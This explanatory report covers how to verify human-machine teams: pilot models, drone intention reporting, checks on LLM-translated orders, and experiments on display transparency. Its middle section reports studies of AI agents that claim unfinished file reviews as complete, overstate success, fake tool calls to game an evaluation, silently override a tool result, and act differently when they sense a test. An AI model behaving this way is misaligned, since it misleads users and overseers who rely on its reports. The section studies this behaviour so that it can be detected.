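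A late answer breaks the original contract, just as a missing one does. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis lists delayed responses among the faults the project analysed. The contract gives the pilot one step to answer, so a verifier has to decide how many seconds a step represents and then check whether pilots can answer in that time. Delays also occur between programs. In the simulator, the co-pilot sometimes repeated an operation because its earlier command had not yet taken effect.

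An interface can enforce some of the model's assumptions about people. For example, the model assumes that pilots abort a landing only during the landing phase, and a display can ensure this by greying out the abort button at other times. This works for actions that the person must not take, but no display can force a pilot to answer an alert, so engineers need another way to handle cases where the pilot doesn't respond.

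### Modelling people who make mistakes

Analysts can include human mistakes in the model from the start, and *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes several ways to do this. A task model breaks an activity into smaller actions. Analysts can then add errors classified by their visible form, such as omitting or repeating an action, and use a model checker to test whether any of them leads to a violation. Rushby's forgetful pilot is a simple version of the same idea, applied to beliefs instead of actions.

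A cognitive model also represents the mental processes behind the actions. Errors can then arise from the model, so analysts need not think of each one in advance. But such models are more complex and so harder to verify. Formal models of workload are rare, according to Wang and Pinto, although workload is an obvious reason for a pilot to miss an alert.

Other models represent what people know and believe. Researchers used one to reconstruct the loss of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and reproduced the official conclusion that just before the crash the pilots believed none of the signals on their displays. In standard models of knowledge, however, anyone who knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them. Unlike the captain in the simulator, a pilot in such a model who knows the aircraft's mode and the autopilot's rules can never be surprised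 by what the autopilot does next.

Probabilities can describe a pilot who usually answers. Suppose the agent repeats an unanswered alert. If the pilot has a 97 per cent chance of answering the repeat too, only 0.18 of the original 200 alerts will remain unanswered on average. But a pilot who missed the first alert while talking to a controller may miss the repeat for the same reason. If the pilot answers only half of the repeats, three alerts remain unanswered, about 17 times as many. The result depends almost entirely on the chance that a pilot who missed the first alert will answer the repeat, which has to be measured.

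The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes two sources for such numbers. Researchers studying diabetes patients who used insulin pumps extracted typical patterns of behaviour from clinical data and calculated how each affected blood glucose. In a pharmacy study, researchers converted experts' estimates of working conditions into error rates and compared possible procedures. The clinical data are clearly the better source, but a team that has never flown has no comparable records. Wang and Pinto found that the formal models they reviewed generally gave little support for uncertainty.

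Simulations can partly fill that gap. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, use them to learn a coarse, finite-state model of human behaviour. A program then determines whether any controller could keep the system safe whatever the modelled person does. If none could, designers can refine the human model or change which actions the automation controls. The researchers demonstrated the method on a simplified driving task. The guarantee covers real drivers only if the simulations captured how people actually drive.

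### Making a drone's intentions visible

Formal models can also show whether a machine produces the reports its partner needs. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose programs are organised around beliefs (what the agent takes to be true), desires (what it wants to bring about) and intentions (the desires it is currently acting on). These structures make it easier to report what the agent is doing, but they don't guarantee a useful report. In CAN, the agent language used in the paper, an agent deleted an intention when it could make no further progress with it, whether the intention had succeeded or failed, so a person who saw it disappear could not tell which had happened.

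They changed the language so that every task has one of four labels: pending, active, success or failure. They also added an estimate of progress, which divides the number of steps taken by the total in the current plan. An agent that has reached the third step of a four-step plan, counting the request and the choice of plan as steps, reports 75 per cent. If that step fails and the agent chooses a five-step plan instead, it goes back to the second step and reports 40 per cent. The drop is accurate, but an operator might take it for a display fault unless the agent also reports that it has changed plans. Because steps can take different amounts of time, an agent that reports 75 per cent may still have most of the flying to do.

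The designer directs a person's attention by specifying beliefs that create a new task whenever they become true. In the example, a drone collects objects and can choose among three flight paths. If a sensor fails, the drone returns to base. If the engine fails, it lands and parks, and the belief "parked" creates a task to send the drone's position to a human teammate, who can fetch it.

Archibald and colleagues translated this drone's program into a model with 44 states and checked several properties, all of which held. A task's label is never "pending" while the drone is working on it. A completed task eventually gets the label "success", and a blocked one "failure". The progress estimate matches the drone's true position in its plan. Whenever the drone believes it has parked, it eventually takes on the task of notifying its teammate.

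These properties cover mistakes that testers could easily miss, because a program that confuses success with failure looks fine as long as every flight succeeds. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a drone that took an hour to start sending its position would satisfy the formula. Taking on the task also doesn't guarantee completing it, since the radio may fail or the person may not be listening. For the search on the moor, a verifier would need a property with a time limit, such as the five seconds allowed for reporting a possible find, and separate evidence about the radio link and the operator.

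### Checking a language model's translation of an order

The co-pilot and the drone accept a small set of messages. If an operator can give orders in ordinary English, engineers cannot list every order in advance, but they can check each one before the machine acts on it. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate the operator's command into signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities such as position must behave over time. For instance, ◇[0,30] g₁ ∧ □[0,30] ¬O₁ means "reach goal 1 at some time in the next 30 seconds, and stay out of obstacle 1 throughout".

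A filter splits the formula into simpler parts and tests each by reachability analysis. This method calculates every starting position from which the vehicle could satisfy that part, given its speed, its surroundings and possible disturbances. If the vehicle's actual position is outside that set, it cannot satisfy the part. The filter then rejects the command and identifies the impossible part so that the language model can explain the problem to the operator. Commands that pass go to the route planner.

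In one simulation, a driverless school bus had to make three stops within 30 minutes, starting at 8.30 a.m., but one stop lay beyond a school zone that was closed until 9. Choi and colleagues asked three language models, ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4, to translate the task and judge whether it was possible. ChatGPT-4o judged it possible, having recorded the closed zone as a line instead of an area and reasoned that the bus could reach the stop without crossing it. The other two gave no definite answer. The filter correctly rejected all three translations. Newer models might well spot the closed zone, but the filter's calculation does not rely on the language model's judgement of what is possible.

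In another test, the researchers altered a small quadcopter's formula to require the quadcopter to be in two separate areas at once. The filter identified that requirement as the only impossible one. The language model then generated a message telling the operator that the areas were too far apart and suggesting separate visits. This report of limits is more useful than a bare refusal because the operator can act on it.

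A command can pass the filter and still be impossible because, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, parts that are possible separately may be impossible together. For example, a drone might be able to reach either of two sites within 30 seconds, but not both. The researchers plan to address this with a method that handles several goals jointly.

The filter can also reject a command that the vehicle could carry out, because some ways of splitting a formula make it stricter. For example, "Do not enter zone 1 until you have reached goal 1" becomes "reach goal 1, and never enter zone 1". If the only route to the next goal ran through zone 1, the filter would reject a possible mission. The stricter, simplified formula does speed up planning. For one 30-second flight, the planner took 286 seconds with the original formula and 41 with the simplified one. Even the faster time is longer than the flight,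 so an operator who changed the order in mid-air would have to wait for a new plan.

The filter also doesn't establish that the formula matches what the operator meant. If a language model translated "search the north side before the south side" as "search both sides", the drone could carry out the mistranslated order and the filter would let it through. The machine would need to show the operator how it has interpreted the order, just as the search aircraft on the moor sends back the boundaries it has stored.

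## Checking that the machine's reports about itself are true

On the moor, the search aircraft could send every message in the table on time and still mislead its operator. Suppose the display reads "Turning north because of fog. 90 per cent confident that the southern area is empty." The fog may have lifted since the aircraft sent the message. A low battery may be the real reason for the turn. Or perhaps only 75 per cent of the areas the aircraft reports as empty with 90 per cent confidence are empty.

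A report is stale if it was true when the machine sent it but is no longer true when the recipient acts on it. It is unfaithful if the stated plan or reason is not what drives the machine's actions, or if the machine has not done what it claims to have done. It is miscalibrated if the stated confidence does not match how often such claims prove right. Each fault needs its own test and remedy. A faster radio link, for example, can make reports less stale but cannot correct a false reason.

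### Measuring delay

To test for stale reports, a verifier measures the delay between an event and its appearance on the operator's display, then compares that delay with the time available to act. The measurement has to start at the event because the machine may take time to detect it. If an aircraft takes eight seconds to recognise that its camera has failed and another second to report it, the radio log may show a delay of only one second, although the operator's information is nine seconds late.

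The average delay doesn't show whether every report arrives in time. Suppose the aircraft announces each change of route 15 seconds before it turns, and the operator needs nine seconds to read the message and veto the change. The message must then arrive within six seconds. In a test of 1,000 messages, 990 take one second and ten take 21 seconds. The average is 1.2 seconds, well under the limit, but ten messages arrive after the aircraft has turned. If a ridge blocked the radio link in all ten cases, the operator can expect late messages whenever the aircraft flies behind that ridge.

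### Comparing announcements with actions

A verifier can test for unfaithful reports by comparing what the machine announces with what it then does. For example, testers could record an aircraft's announced manoeuvres and check each one against the flight path.

| Conditions | Announced | Carried out as announced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 460 | 456 | 99% |
| Abnormal (fog, a failed sensor or a weak radio link) | 40 | 24 | 60% |
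| **Total** | **500** | **480** | **96%** |

This aircraft would meet a requirement of 95 per cent overall. But two in five announcements are wrong in abnormal conditions, when the operator needs them most because the aircraft's behaviour is hardest to guess. The overall figure also depends on the mix of manoeuvres tested. If the testers doubled the number of normal manoeuvres and got the same results, it would rise to 97.5 per cent with no change to the aircraft.

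A requirement should therefore set a separate rate for abnormal conditions, and testers need enough trials to measure it. With only 40 manoeuvres, the true rate could plausibly be between 45 and 74 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 95 per cent, testers would need 59 independent abnormal manoeuvres in a row without a mismatch.

The aircraft's log can help explain the 16 abnormal mismatches. If the stored plan matched the announcement when it was sent but changed later, the announcement became outdated and the aircraft should have sent a correction. If the plan never matched, the announcement was unfaithful.

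An aircraft that announces a turn "because of fog" passes this test if it turns for any reason. To check the reason, testers can repeat the flight in a simulator without the fog. If the aircraft still turns, something else was enough to cause it. They should then restore the fog and give the aircraft a full battery, since fog and a low battery might each be enough to cause the turn.

### Where the report comes from

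These tests are easier to pass if the report and the action come from the same data. Archibald and colleagues modelled a drone program with explicit beliefs and intentions, in which the rules that remove a task also label it a success or failure. A display that reads those labels shows the record that the program itself uses. Archibald and colleagues follow an IEEE standard that requires transparent information to be honest and relevant to the causes of an action, and this design largely meets that requirement.

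Even so, such a display can be wrong about the world. If a faulty altimeter reads zero, the program may hold the belief that the drone has parked when it is stuck in a tree. The display then accurately reports a false belief. A verifier has to compare the program's beliefs with independent measurements, such as the drone's surveyed position.

A learned policy, which a machine acquires through training, may store nothing that corresponds to "avoid the fog". Its designers can train it to produce explanations, but these are additional outputs, and training may make them plausible without making them true. The same applies when a language model explains its own actions. Engineers can avoid part of the problem by generating reports from the log. For example, ordinary software can count the files an agent has opened and display "12 of 15", although this doesn't show why the agent opened them.

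### Do reasoning models state what influenced them?

Reasoning models are language models that write a chain of thought before they answer. To test whether the chain of thought reveals what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note attributing one answer to an authority. If the hint changes the answer, the chain of thought should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of such cases in which it does.

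Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study of this kind in 2025 that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports its result as a faithfulness rate as low as 25 per cent for some types of hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), apparently citing the same study, says reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. On either figure, someone reading the reasoning would often have missed what produced the answer.

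Those models are now old. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other language models, though that research tested only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, because a model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor if it omits an important factor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

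Newer models may be harder to check by reading their written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another test changes the model's written reasoning instead of the question. Researchers cut the text short, remove steps or insert an error, then check whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model probably did not need that part of the text to reach its answer.

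### Agents that report unfinished work as finished

An agent's actions can be logged, so they are easier to check than its reasons. *MCAIR* (2026) reduces the check to two yes-or-no judgements, whether the record shows that the agent completed the task and whether its final report claims that it did. The report is unfaithful if it claims completion and the record does not show it, so an agent that fails and admits it has reported faithfully.

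The opposite error, *r* < *e*, also matters in a team because a partner may wait for a machine that has already finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found this error in embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it failed to report this and usually kept moving. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the error in only four episodes.

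False claims of completion are more dangerous. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as checking a payments service before its release. All the files fitted within each model's working memory, and the researchers neither told the agents to cheat nor pressured them. They hid defects in the files and used the logs to determine which files each agent had looked at, counting a file if the agent had seen even one line of it. A language model then compared the agent's final report with that record.

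| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs, and their reports were misleading in 80.4 per cent of those runs. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

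In a further experiment, the researchers required six of the models to delegate part of the work to other agents. This increased the share of runs that covered every file, but 83 to 100 per cent of the remaining incomplete reviews, depending on the model, still did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without checking them. In a team with several machines, a verifier therefore has to trace each report back to the machine that did the work.

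These rates do not apply to every task. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary work. It sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent).

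Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69 per cent, the agent had overstated its success. One agent said its repair would create missing database tables before other programs needed them. The user restarted the server, met the same errors and challenged the agent, which only then found that its code discarded every database instruction because each began with a comment. On average, dealing with a disputed claim took 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures that users describe, likewise lists false accounts of an agent's actions more often (679 times) than false accounts of its surroundings (213), its tools (204) or its sources (52).

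Results from one honesty test may not carry over to another. Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6 per cent of cases, against 65.2 per cent for the earlier Sonnet 4.6, according to a company blog's summary of Anthropic's system card (Digital Applied, 2026). Yet in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 left 53 of 100 incomplete and was misleading about 40 of them. Instructions can also affect honesty. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often followed standing instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A verifier should therefore test the agent on the team's own tasks, with the exact instructions it will have in use.

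Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause the problem. If a grader sees only the final message, a convincing claim of completion can earn the same reward as the completed work. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by an earlier model, o3. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

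A second program can check the machine's reports against the log of its work before they reach a person. Yang and colleagues built one with GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log. It scored 93 per cent on a measure that counts both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims. The check works only if the log is genuine. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which agents tried to game an evaluation, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The log should therefore come from software that the agent cannot alter.

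### Translating internal activity into text

Logs do not record a model's reasons, so some researchers look for them in its internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy turns a snapshot of internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

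One case shows how the method can expose an unfaithful report. The researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to use the tool and report results accurately, but it answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this explanation. An automated co-pilot that replaced a faulty sensor's reading with its own estimate would hide the fault from the pilot.

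The descriptions need checking because they often contain false statements. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring words. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), investigators using this tool succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts to uncover a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, compared with less than 3 per cent without it. The method takes too much computation to run on every word of a long record.

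Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Other methods are in development. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trace how a model's reasoning develops through its layers and train a classifier to recognise where it becomes unfaithful.

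Internal activity also raises a doubt about the tests described earlier, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of such awareness on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding test, but in less than 1 per cent of the ordinary conversations it examined. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a more recent finding for Claude Mythos 5.2, that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts internal evidence linked a choice by the model to its treating the situation as a test. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour. A verifier can check for such an effect by comparing the error rate in a sample of reports from real use with the rate in testing.

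### Checking stated confidence

To test for miscalibration, engineers group claims by stated confidence and calculate how often the claims in each group are right. Suppose the search aircraft identifies 400 warm spots as people, and the rescue party later finds out what each one was.

| Stated confidence | Warm spots | Actually people | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 48 | 48% |
| 70% | 100 | 66 | 66% |
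| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% |

A calibration curve plots the success rate against the stated confidence. For a perfectly calibrated machine, all the points lie on the diagonal. Here the first two are close to it, but the third is 15 percentage points too low. The average gap, weighted by the number of spots, is 9 percentage points and is called the expected calibration error.

Engineers need a separate calibration curve for each kind of condition. For example, software might always state 80 per cent confidence but be right 95 per cent of the time in clear air and 20 per cent of the time in fog. If a fifth of its detections occur in fog, it is right 80 per cent of the time overall, so its calibration looks perfect, but an operator who believed the figure in fog would usually be wrong. Even when the figures are correct, people may not use them well, so engineers also need to test how people use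 them.

### Detecting that the machine has left its design domain

A machine's confidence is least reliable outside its operational design domain. A neural network can assign high confidence to its output for an image unlike any in its training data. Low confidence can be a warning sign, but high confidence does not prove that conditions are normal. Larwood and colleagues note that techniques for quantifying uncertainty exist but are routinely left out of AI systems.

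The simplest detection method is to measure the conditions that define the domain, such as wind and visibility, and compare them with set limits. This works only for conditions that designers have listed and sensors can measure. Another method calculates how far a new input lies from the training data and warns when the distance is too great. It can catch an unfamiliar landscape but miss a walker under a reflective blanket, because the infrared picture looks like ordinary moorland. A third method runs several separately trained models and treats disagreement as a warning, though models trained on similar data may all make the same mistake. Engineers can also test performance directly, such as by placing heat sources on the moor and checking that the aircraft finds them, but this reveals a problem only after performance has declined.

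The success rate of each of these methods depends on which unfamiliar conditions the testers choose. Larwood and colleagues call validating a design domain an open research question. The AI Security Institute says that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood.

A high detection rate can also be misleading. Suppose the aircraft spends 50 of 1,000 minutes outside its domain. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those minutes, and gives false alarms in 5 per cent of the rest, would produce 45 minutes of correct warnings and about 48 minutes of false ones. The operator might start to ignore the warnings. In the five minutes the detector misses, the aircraft could report areas as covered that it had not properly searched.

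Testers can get a more realistic estimate of how the detector will cope with unforeseen conditions by keeping some test conditions secret from the engineers who build it. If the detector catches 90 per cent of the fog the engineers prepared for but only 40 per cent of the smoke they did not, the lower figure is the better guide.

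## Testing with people whether the shared information helps

Even a true, prompt and well-calibrated report is useful only if people decide better with it than without it. Researchers can't establish that from proofs or logs, so they have people do the same task with different displays. In most published experiments of this kind, a machine gives advice and a display shows more or less of the reasoning behind it. The results conflict, partly because people can get better at accepting right advice without getting better at rejecting wrong advice.

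### Setting up the experiment

Suppose the designers of the search aircraft want to know whether operators should see why the software labels a warm spot as a person. They could build two displays that differ only in whether they show the reasons, and have every operator use both. Half the operators would start with one display and half with the other, so that practice doesn't favour either.

Some of the aircraft's advice in the test has to be wrong. If every spot it identified as a person really was one, an operator who agreed without looking would get a perfect score. With a mixture of right and wrong advice, researchers can measure disuse and misuse separately. Disuse lowers the hit rate, which is the share of right advice that people accept, and misuse lowers the correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong advice that they reject.

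The reason the advice is wrong also matters. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments, with 208 and 163 people, who decided whether to close a school because of forecast snow. Some saw the data behind the forecast. In the first experiment, forecasts were wrong because weather is hard to predict, and the data supported the mistaken forecast. In the second, the program had miscalculated, so the data could expose the mistake. On the moor, a display of reasons might likewise reveal that the software had misread a temperature, but not that it had mistaken a sheep for a crouching person of the same size and temperature. A test that contained only miscalculations would make the display look more useful than it is.

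Researchers usually also measure decision time, workload, trust and situation awareness. Participants may rate their workload after each decision, or fill in a questionnaire at the end about factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. To measure situation awareness, researchers can freeze a simulation, hide the screen and ask participants what is happening and what will happen next.

None of these measures can replace the two rates. Short cites a pooled analysis in which making a machine more reliable raised people's trust in it about twice as much as their dependence on it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

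### Why one accuracy score is not enough

Suppose the aircraft makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. With a plain display, operators accept 64 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With a display that shows reasons, they accept 72 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The accuracy of their decisions rises from 74 to 82 per cent, but they still catch only 10 of the aircraft's 20 errors.

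Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general readiness to agree. It uses a function, z, that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.9) is 1.28. If H is the share of right advice accepted and F the share of wrong advice accepted, then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

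A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a negative c means they lean towards agreeing. The table adds a third invented display, which helps operators reject wrong advice but does not affect how much right advice they accept.

| | Plain display | Display that helps people accept right advice | Display that helps people reject wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 90% | 80% |
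| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 82% | 77% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Bias (c) | −0.42 | −0.64 | −0.20 |
| Errors accepted per 100 recommendations | 10 | 10 | About 7 |

The second and third displays have the same sensitivity, and the second has the higher accuracy, but only the third reduces the number of times people accept wrong advice. Which display is better depends on how serious each mistake is. On the moor, the second is probably better, because rejecting right advice could leave the walker behind, while accepting wrong advice sends the rescue party to a sheep. For a runway aid that sometimes leaves too small a gap between landings, accepting wrong advice is more dangerous. A requirement should therefore set a separate limit for each type of mistake.

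Comparing the operators' score with the machine's own is also useful. Someone who accepted all 100 recommendations would be right 80 times, which is better than the operators managed with the plain display. Short cites several studies in which people did better with automation than without it, but no better than the automation would have done alone.

### Choosing between two vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments on one task. A participant chooses which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission by comparing how long each would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could spot it. The importance of each factor varies by mission, and conditions such as rain along the route can change the figures. A program recommends one of the vehicles.

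The low-transparency display shows how much importance the program gives each factor. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle the program rates better on each factor, with bar charts of its calculations. If the program has failed to account for rain, the rain symbol is missing from the chart. Some correct recommendations also contain a harmless error, so participants can't reject advice whenever they notice a mistake.

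*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 missions with a program whose advice was right 75 per cent of the time. With high transparency, they accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more. Their sensitivity improved, but they rejected no more of the wrong advice, as in the second column of the table.

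One possible explanation is automation bias, in which people use a machine's advice as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing the evidence themselves. A detailed chart may make the advice look well founded to someone who hasn't checked it. The chart's design could also be partly responsible, since a missing symbol may be harder to notice than a wrong one.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found more direct evidence that people check less. Participants could accept a small penalty to verify the advice with a calculator. Those with the more transparent display did so less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. The paper counts the reduced checking as a benefit, but for a verifier it is one only if the skipped checks were unnecessary. When a mistake would cost participants more money,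 they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice.

### Separating the reasons from the recommendation

In most of these experiments, the extra information came with a recommendation, so it was unclear how much each contributed. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the two effects. They divided 142 students into groups that received no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount. Everyone completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. After each choice, the two groups with extra information also judged whether it was accurate.

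Recommendations made choices faster and more accurate, but they made people worse at recognising inaccurate information. Extra information improved the accuracy of choices significantly only when a recommendation came with it. People seem to have examined the information more closely when they had no recommendation, but they didn't choose better as a result.

A designer might try to get both benefits by having people choose before they see the machine's choice. But this takes time, and the controller in the earlier runway example did not have enough time for both steps.

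### Letting people ask for the reasons

Another idea is to show the reasons only on request, since somebody who asks for them is more likely to read them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this on the vehicle task in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), in two experiments with 73 and 88 participants. The advice was right 80 per cent of the time. Participants chose the detailed display on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. In the first, they chose it more often for missions they considered difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Twelve people in the first experiment and 21 in the second never chose it.

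Having the choice did not improve sensitivity in either experiment. A display that was always detailed did not produce a clear overall gain either. In the first experiment, the detailed display raised the hit rate from 88 to 92 per cent but also made people more inclined to agree. In the second, it improved sensitivity among people who used it in the last of three blocks, but not among those who used it in the first. People may need practice before they can use the extra information, so a short test could miss the benefit.

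Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones by their group. Across all six, the detailed display increased hit rates, sensitivity, trust and perceived usability, and reduced decision time and workload. It did not make people reject wrong advice more often, and it increased their bias towards agreeing with advice. In the two new experiments, hit rates improved by 0.43 and 0.46 standard deviations.

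In those two experiments, each participant saw only about ten wrong recommendations with each display, compared with about 40 right ones, so a small improvement in catching errors would have been harder to detect than a similar improvement in accepting right advice. The pooled result makes this a less likely explanation for the lack of improvement in catching errors. But the six experiments used much the same task, so they can't show whether a different display would help.

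### Does stated confidence help?

In the 2024 experiment, about half the participants also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned that these words meant 90 and 60 per cent. The information had no net effect on any outcome, although people did use it. When the program was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. Their ability to tell right from wrong advice stayed the same.

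A simple calculation helps to explain this. The two levels appeared equally often, and the advice was right 90 per cent of the time when confidence was high and 60 per cent when it was low. Someone who accepted every recommendation would therefore be right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who accepted high-confidence advice but chose the other vehicle whenever confidence was low would be right (90 + 40) ÷ 2 = 65 per cent of the time, so low-confidence advice was worth checking but not worth rejecting automatically.

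The paper contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots had to respond to ice on their aircraft. High-confidence advice was right 89 per cent of the time and low-confidence advice only 25 per cent. If the two kinds of advice had been equally common and there had been only two possible responses, pilots would have been right 57 per cent of the time by accepting all the advice and 82 per cent by rejecting only the low-confidence advice. Pilots who saw the confidence information were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only the system's overall reliability. However, some routinely rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

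A calibration test would not reveal this difference, because a program can be perfectly calibrated and still never report confidence low enough to change a decision. Engineers should therefore work out what a person ought to do at each reported confidence level before testing whether people do it.

### Pilots with four tasks at once

Participants in the vehicle experiments made one decision at a time. In the US Army report *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours did four tasks at once: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. A program estimated their workload from a model of these tasks. When the estimate rose too high, the program either offered to take over a task or took it over automatically, and it could return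 the task later in the same way.

The researchers varied the display and the type of handover. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the program would act, while the opaque display had only the switches for the automation. With voluntary handover, the program made a suggestion by changing the colour of a switch, and the aviator decided whether to follow it. With forced handover, the program made the change itself. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each combination.

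Situation awareness scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Perceiving the current state | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding it | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Foreseeing what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

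Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays raised workload and weakened situation awareness, and they recommend opaque displays as the default. Their detailed results only partly support this. With the transparent display, aviators understood less, mainly when handover was forced, but were much better at predicting what would come next. Their self-rated workload hardly changed.

The finding of higher workload comes from a combined analysis of ten measures. When the researchers tested each one separately, only a measure of multitasking and the response to warning lights differed reliably between the displays. By the report's scoring rule, the averages for both were better with the transparent display. These results are too inconsistent to justify hiding the program's reasoning from pilots.

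The case for voluntary handover is stronger, because understanding was better with it on both displays. But one question measuring understanding asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people who had operated the switches themselves would find that easier to answer. Perception was also slightly worse with voluntary handover. The aviators spent less time watching the fuel task while the program was handling it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as trust, but it could also be complacency, since the program was designed to perform that task imperfectly.

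### When more reasoning makes matters worse

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues studied how much of its reasoning a software agent should show. Participants supervised a three-vehicle convoy through a simulated environment while looking out for targets. When trouble lay ahead, the agent proposed another route, which the participant accepted or rejected.

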